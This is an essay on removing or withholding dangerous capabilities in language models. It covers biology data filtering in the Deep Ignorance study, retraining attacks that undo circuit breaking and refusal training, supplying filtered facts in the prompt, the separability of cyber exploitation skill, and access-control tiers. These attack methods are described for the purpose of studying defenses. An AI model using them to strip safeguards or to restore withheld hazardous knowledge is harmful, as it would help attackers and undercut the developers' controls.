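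Removing the protocol prevents the first task and loses 0.01% of useful work, while preventing the second task loses at least 15%. Both figures are minimums set by what the tasks require, so better training cannot lower them, but the loss can be larger if the network is entangled.

The calculation assumes there is only one way to do each task. If a second protocol would also work, the developer has to remove both. A developer could also leave all the individual capabilities in place and remove only the model's ability to combine them into an attack. This might have almost no effect on useful capabilities, but the model could probably relearn how to combine them quickly.

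### Filtering out specialist knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest test of removing a rare ingredient from training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. One question asks which viral vector (a virus adapted to carry genes) works efficiently in both dividing and non-dividing cells, which a gene therapist would also want to know.

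The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and went straight into training. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled documents, could then judge the rest.

O'Brien's team compared two filters. The strong filter dropped every document that the blocklist flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those in a shorter final stage. The weak filter used the classifier in the final stage and dropped only 5.0% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

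Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, where each model rated every answer separately without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology on tests of common sense, reading comprehension and 53 academic and professional subjects. Adjacent knowledge is harder to preserve, because a blocklist that drops one document in twelve must drop a lot of harmless biology. The researchers accept that this may affect the models in ways that standard tests miss.

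#### Retraining the filtered models

The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models substantially resisted this retraining for up to 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

One of the safeguards they compared was circuit breaking, a post-hoc method that makes a model's activations on harmful text orthogonal to the original ones. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid it. The same training did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats, presumably because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

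In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much training, since the attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. Anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more. O'Brien's group argues that good training text would be harder to obtain than computing time. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. This protection is weaker for anything an attacker can download than for knowledge that few people have.

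The team also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology helped them guess. Leaving knowledge out seems more reliable than trying to overwrite it.

Filtering also held up when Roland and colleagues tested it in 2026, and their larger models did not close the gap with unfiltered ones.

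### Finding flaws in software

Suppose a program sets aside space for a name of 64 characters but copies in whatever the user types, however long. A programmer who notices this will report that long names can crash the program, while an attacker may see a way to overwrite nearby memory. Both have to read the code, follow the input and spot the false assumption that the name will fit, so a model that could not do this would also be bad at debugging.

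If the argument is right, training models only to be better programmers should also improve their cyber ability. Events in 2026 mostly fit that prediction. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced as a general-purpose model that was unusually good at computer security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks and that its skills came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

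The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reached a similar conclusion after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in its tests. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI sees cyberattack ability increasingly emerging as a by-product of general progress in autonomy and programming. But testing a finished model doesn't show which part of its training produced an ability.

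*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead conjectures that most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning directly on cyberattacks, which it calls an almost perfect task for training with automatically checked rewards. If cyber ability does depend on special training, a developer can leave that training out.

#### What happened when Anthropic left it out

Anthropic has tried both to reduce cyber ability and to avoid training it. While training Claude Opus 4.7, the company experimented with "efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", in its own words as quoted by ITPro. The finished model's cyber ability was less advanced than Mythos Preview's, but the two models also differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot establish whether the effort worked. Testing that would require a second Opus 4.7 trained in the same way but without the effort to reduce cyber ability.

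Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Opus 5* that it intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on cyber tasks. Opus 5 still became much better at them than its predecessor, which Anthropic attributes to the model's greater general ability. It nearly matched Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at finding vulnerabilities. This is the best evidence that skill at finding vulnerabilities comes with general coding ability and that a developer cannot avoid it just by leaving out cyber training.

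Exploitation, or turning a flaw into a working attack, may be a distinct skill from finding the flaw. On a test that measures both, Opus 5 found flaws about as successfully as Mythos 5 but was far worse at exploiting them. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) had written that exploitation was what worried them most about Mythos Preview, because the model could develop the individual steps of an attack and chain them together.

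General coding ability does not obviously explain the gap. Opus 5 beat Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, on one of Anthropic's main tests of coding and knowledge work. Exploitation may therefore require something beyond general coding ability that training can supply or omit. If so, developers could limit exploitation, the more dangerous half of the skill, without harming the useful half.

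Mythos 5 may instead be better at chaining an attack together because it is better at long, complex tasks in general. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's earlier models grew with the length and complexity of the task. If this explanation is right, the gap would close as ordinary models improve, with or without cyber training.

#### A harder test in December

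Models have improved rapidly since April. The test that Mythos Preview was the first to complete simulated an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder test, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs.

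AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show that the safeguards left the ability fully intact, but not what the public can get the models to do. The results also do not establish whether OpenAI trained the models for such attacks, so they are weaker evidence than those from Opus 5 about whether cyber ability can be separated.

The gradient routing and filtering experiments are compatible with this pessimism, since they measured how well a model predicts text about cybersecurity. By that measure, GRAM removed cybersecurity about as well as filtering did. But a model could be poor at predicting security papers and still find the mistake in the 64-character example, because everything it needs is in the code.

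Even if a model's security skills could be perfectly separated from its other programming skills, removing them would also hinder defenders, who need the same skills as attackers. For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, so that developers could repair them.

### Willingness to help

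The ingredient argument fits dispositions badly. To write an insult or agree to a harmful request, a model needs only the language and helpfulness it uses for everything else, not any rare fact. Developers therefore usually add a tendency to refuse instead of removing something. An attacker who retrains the model only has to weaken that tendency, without teaching it anything new. This is probably one reason safety training has tended not to survive more than a few dozen steps of hostile retraining.

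Filtering training data works less well for harmful behaviour than for knowledge. Maini et al. (2025) and Li et al. (2025) trained models on data with toxic or otherwise harmful text removed. After safety training, these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. Both papers suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. O'Brien et al. tested some of the Maini models and found that filtering did not consistently make them harder to retrain either.

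O'Brien's team proposes that the difference lies in how precise the capability is. A scientific fact is precise and comes from a few documents, so a model trained without them lacks that fact, but a model can pick up rudeness or compliance from almost any text. The proposal fits the results so far, but the experiments on toxicity and biology used different models and attacks, so no one has compared the two under the same conditions.

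### What developers do at present

For their most capable models, developers mainly control access to dangerous capabilities instead of removing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

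The practice began in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When a user's query to Fable 5 touched on certain risky topics, a less capable model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic accepted that some of the blocked requests would be harmless.

The rules for Opus 5 show how a developer can allow some uses of a skill and block others. Anthropic lets the model look for flaws in source code, but blocks it from searching compiled programs for them, running penetration tests or writing exploits. The people who maintain a program have its source code, while an outsider often has only the compiled version, so a search of compiled code is more likely to be hostile. Classifiers can use this difference to distinguish the requests even when the model relies on the same weights for both.

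OpenAI took a similar approach when it could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability under its safety policy. The measures it announced included more testing of its safeguards and security controls.

Anthropic has experimented with filtering information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its training data. By 2025 several other developers had mentioned similar efforts, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. Anthropic warns that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or GRAM to separate cleanly.

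Access controls suit general skills, because the developer can give defenders the full ability and withhold it from strangers. But anyone who steals the weights gets the capability. If the developer publishes the weights, the safeguards around the model no longer apply.

### Looking it up or working it out

Removing specialist knowledge may also achieve little if a capable model can replace it. The model could find the missing facts with a search tool, derive them from what it still knows, or learn them again if its weights keep changing after release.

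*Deep Ignorance* tested the simplest version of this objection. The researchers had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking prevented them from using the abstract, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstract.

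O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker with a search tool could read the same facts without the model, so the model would add little. This is convincing for questions that are easy to answer with the right page, but less so for a long procedure that draws on dozens of papers, because the hard part is understanding and combining them, and a capable model could do that for the attacker.

A model can work out some missing facts from others it knows, just as the area of a room can be calculated from its length and width. Other facts are the results of experiments, and reasoning can narrow down the possible results but cannot replace the experiment. Much of the specialist knowledge in virology is experimental, so removing it is more likely to work. But a good enough reader can usually deduce a program's flaws from its code, so removing security texts would not hide those flaws from a model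 for long.

The reply to this objection when Roland and colleagues presented GRAM was that a developer could notice an attacker supplying so much virology.

Removal protects more when an attacker has to supply more text to restore the capability. The virology text that trained the 800-million-weight GRAM model would fill a million-token prompt 40 times, so someone who needed all that expertise would be easy to spot. A single protocol, however, might fill only a few pages. Removing narrower knowledge does less harm to useful work, but an attacker can put that knowledge back more easily. Removal therefore works best when the knowledge is both narrow and hard to find outside the model.

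The same weakness can be useful to a developer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use facts in a separate database and letting the model retrieve them only for trusted users. A vetted virologist would then have an assistant with access to the filtered knowledge, even though the model's weights contained none of it.

### Experiments on knowledge, skill and disposition

It is unclear whether removing specialist knowledge from a model still helps when the user can search for it. Researchers could give novices a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one and randomly assign them to use a search engine alone, a search engine with a filtered model, or a search engine with an unfiltered model. If only the unfiltered model improved on the search engine alone, removal would be worthwhile. If both models helped equally, users would have made up for the removed knowledge by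 searching. Researchers could also train models with broader and narrower filters and test them on medicine and ordinary biology to measure how much useful capability each filter removes.

To test whether exploiting software flaws is separable from general programming skill, developers would need pairs of models with the same amount of programming training, one with security texts and tasks and one without. They would compare the two on debugging, finding flaws and exploiting them, and repeat this at several model sizes. If the models without security training debugged equally well but remained poor at exploitation at larger sizes, exploitation would require something beyond general programming skill. If they caught up, it would be a by-product of that skill. Developers would also need to test how easily the largest pair learns exploitation from new examples, because leaving out security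 training offers little protection if a model can learn what it missed from a few dozen examples.

To test disposition, researchers could train models on the same scientific text but vary how many examples of toxic or harmful behaviour they see. After giving each model identical safety training, they would count the retraining steps needed to make it comply with harmful requests. They would run the same test on models that lack the relevant scientific knowledge, and score both whether the models complied and whether their answers were correct. If filtering out bad behaviour made no difference to compliance, but filtering out the science kept the answers wrong, developers should use removal to limit what models know and other safeguards to limit what they are willing to do.
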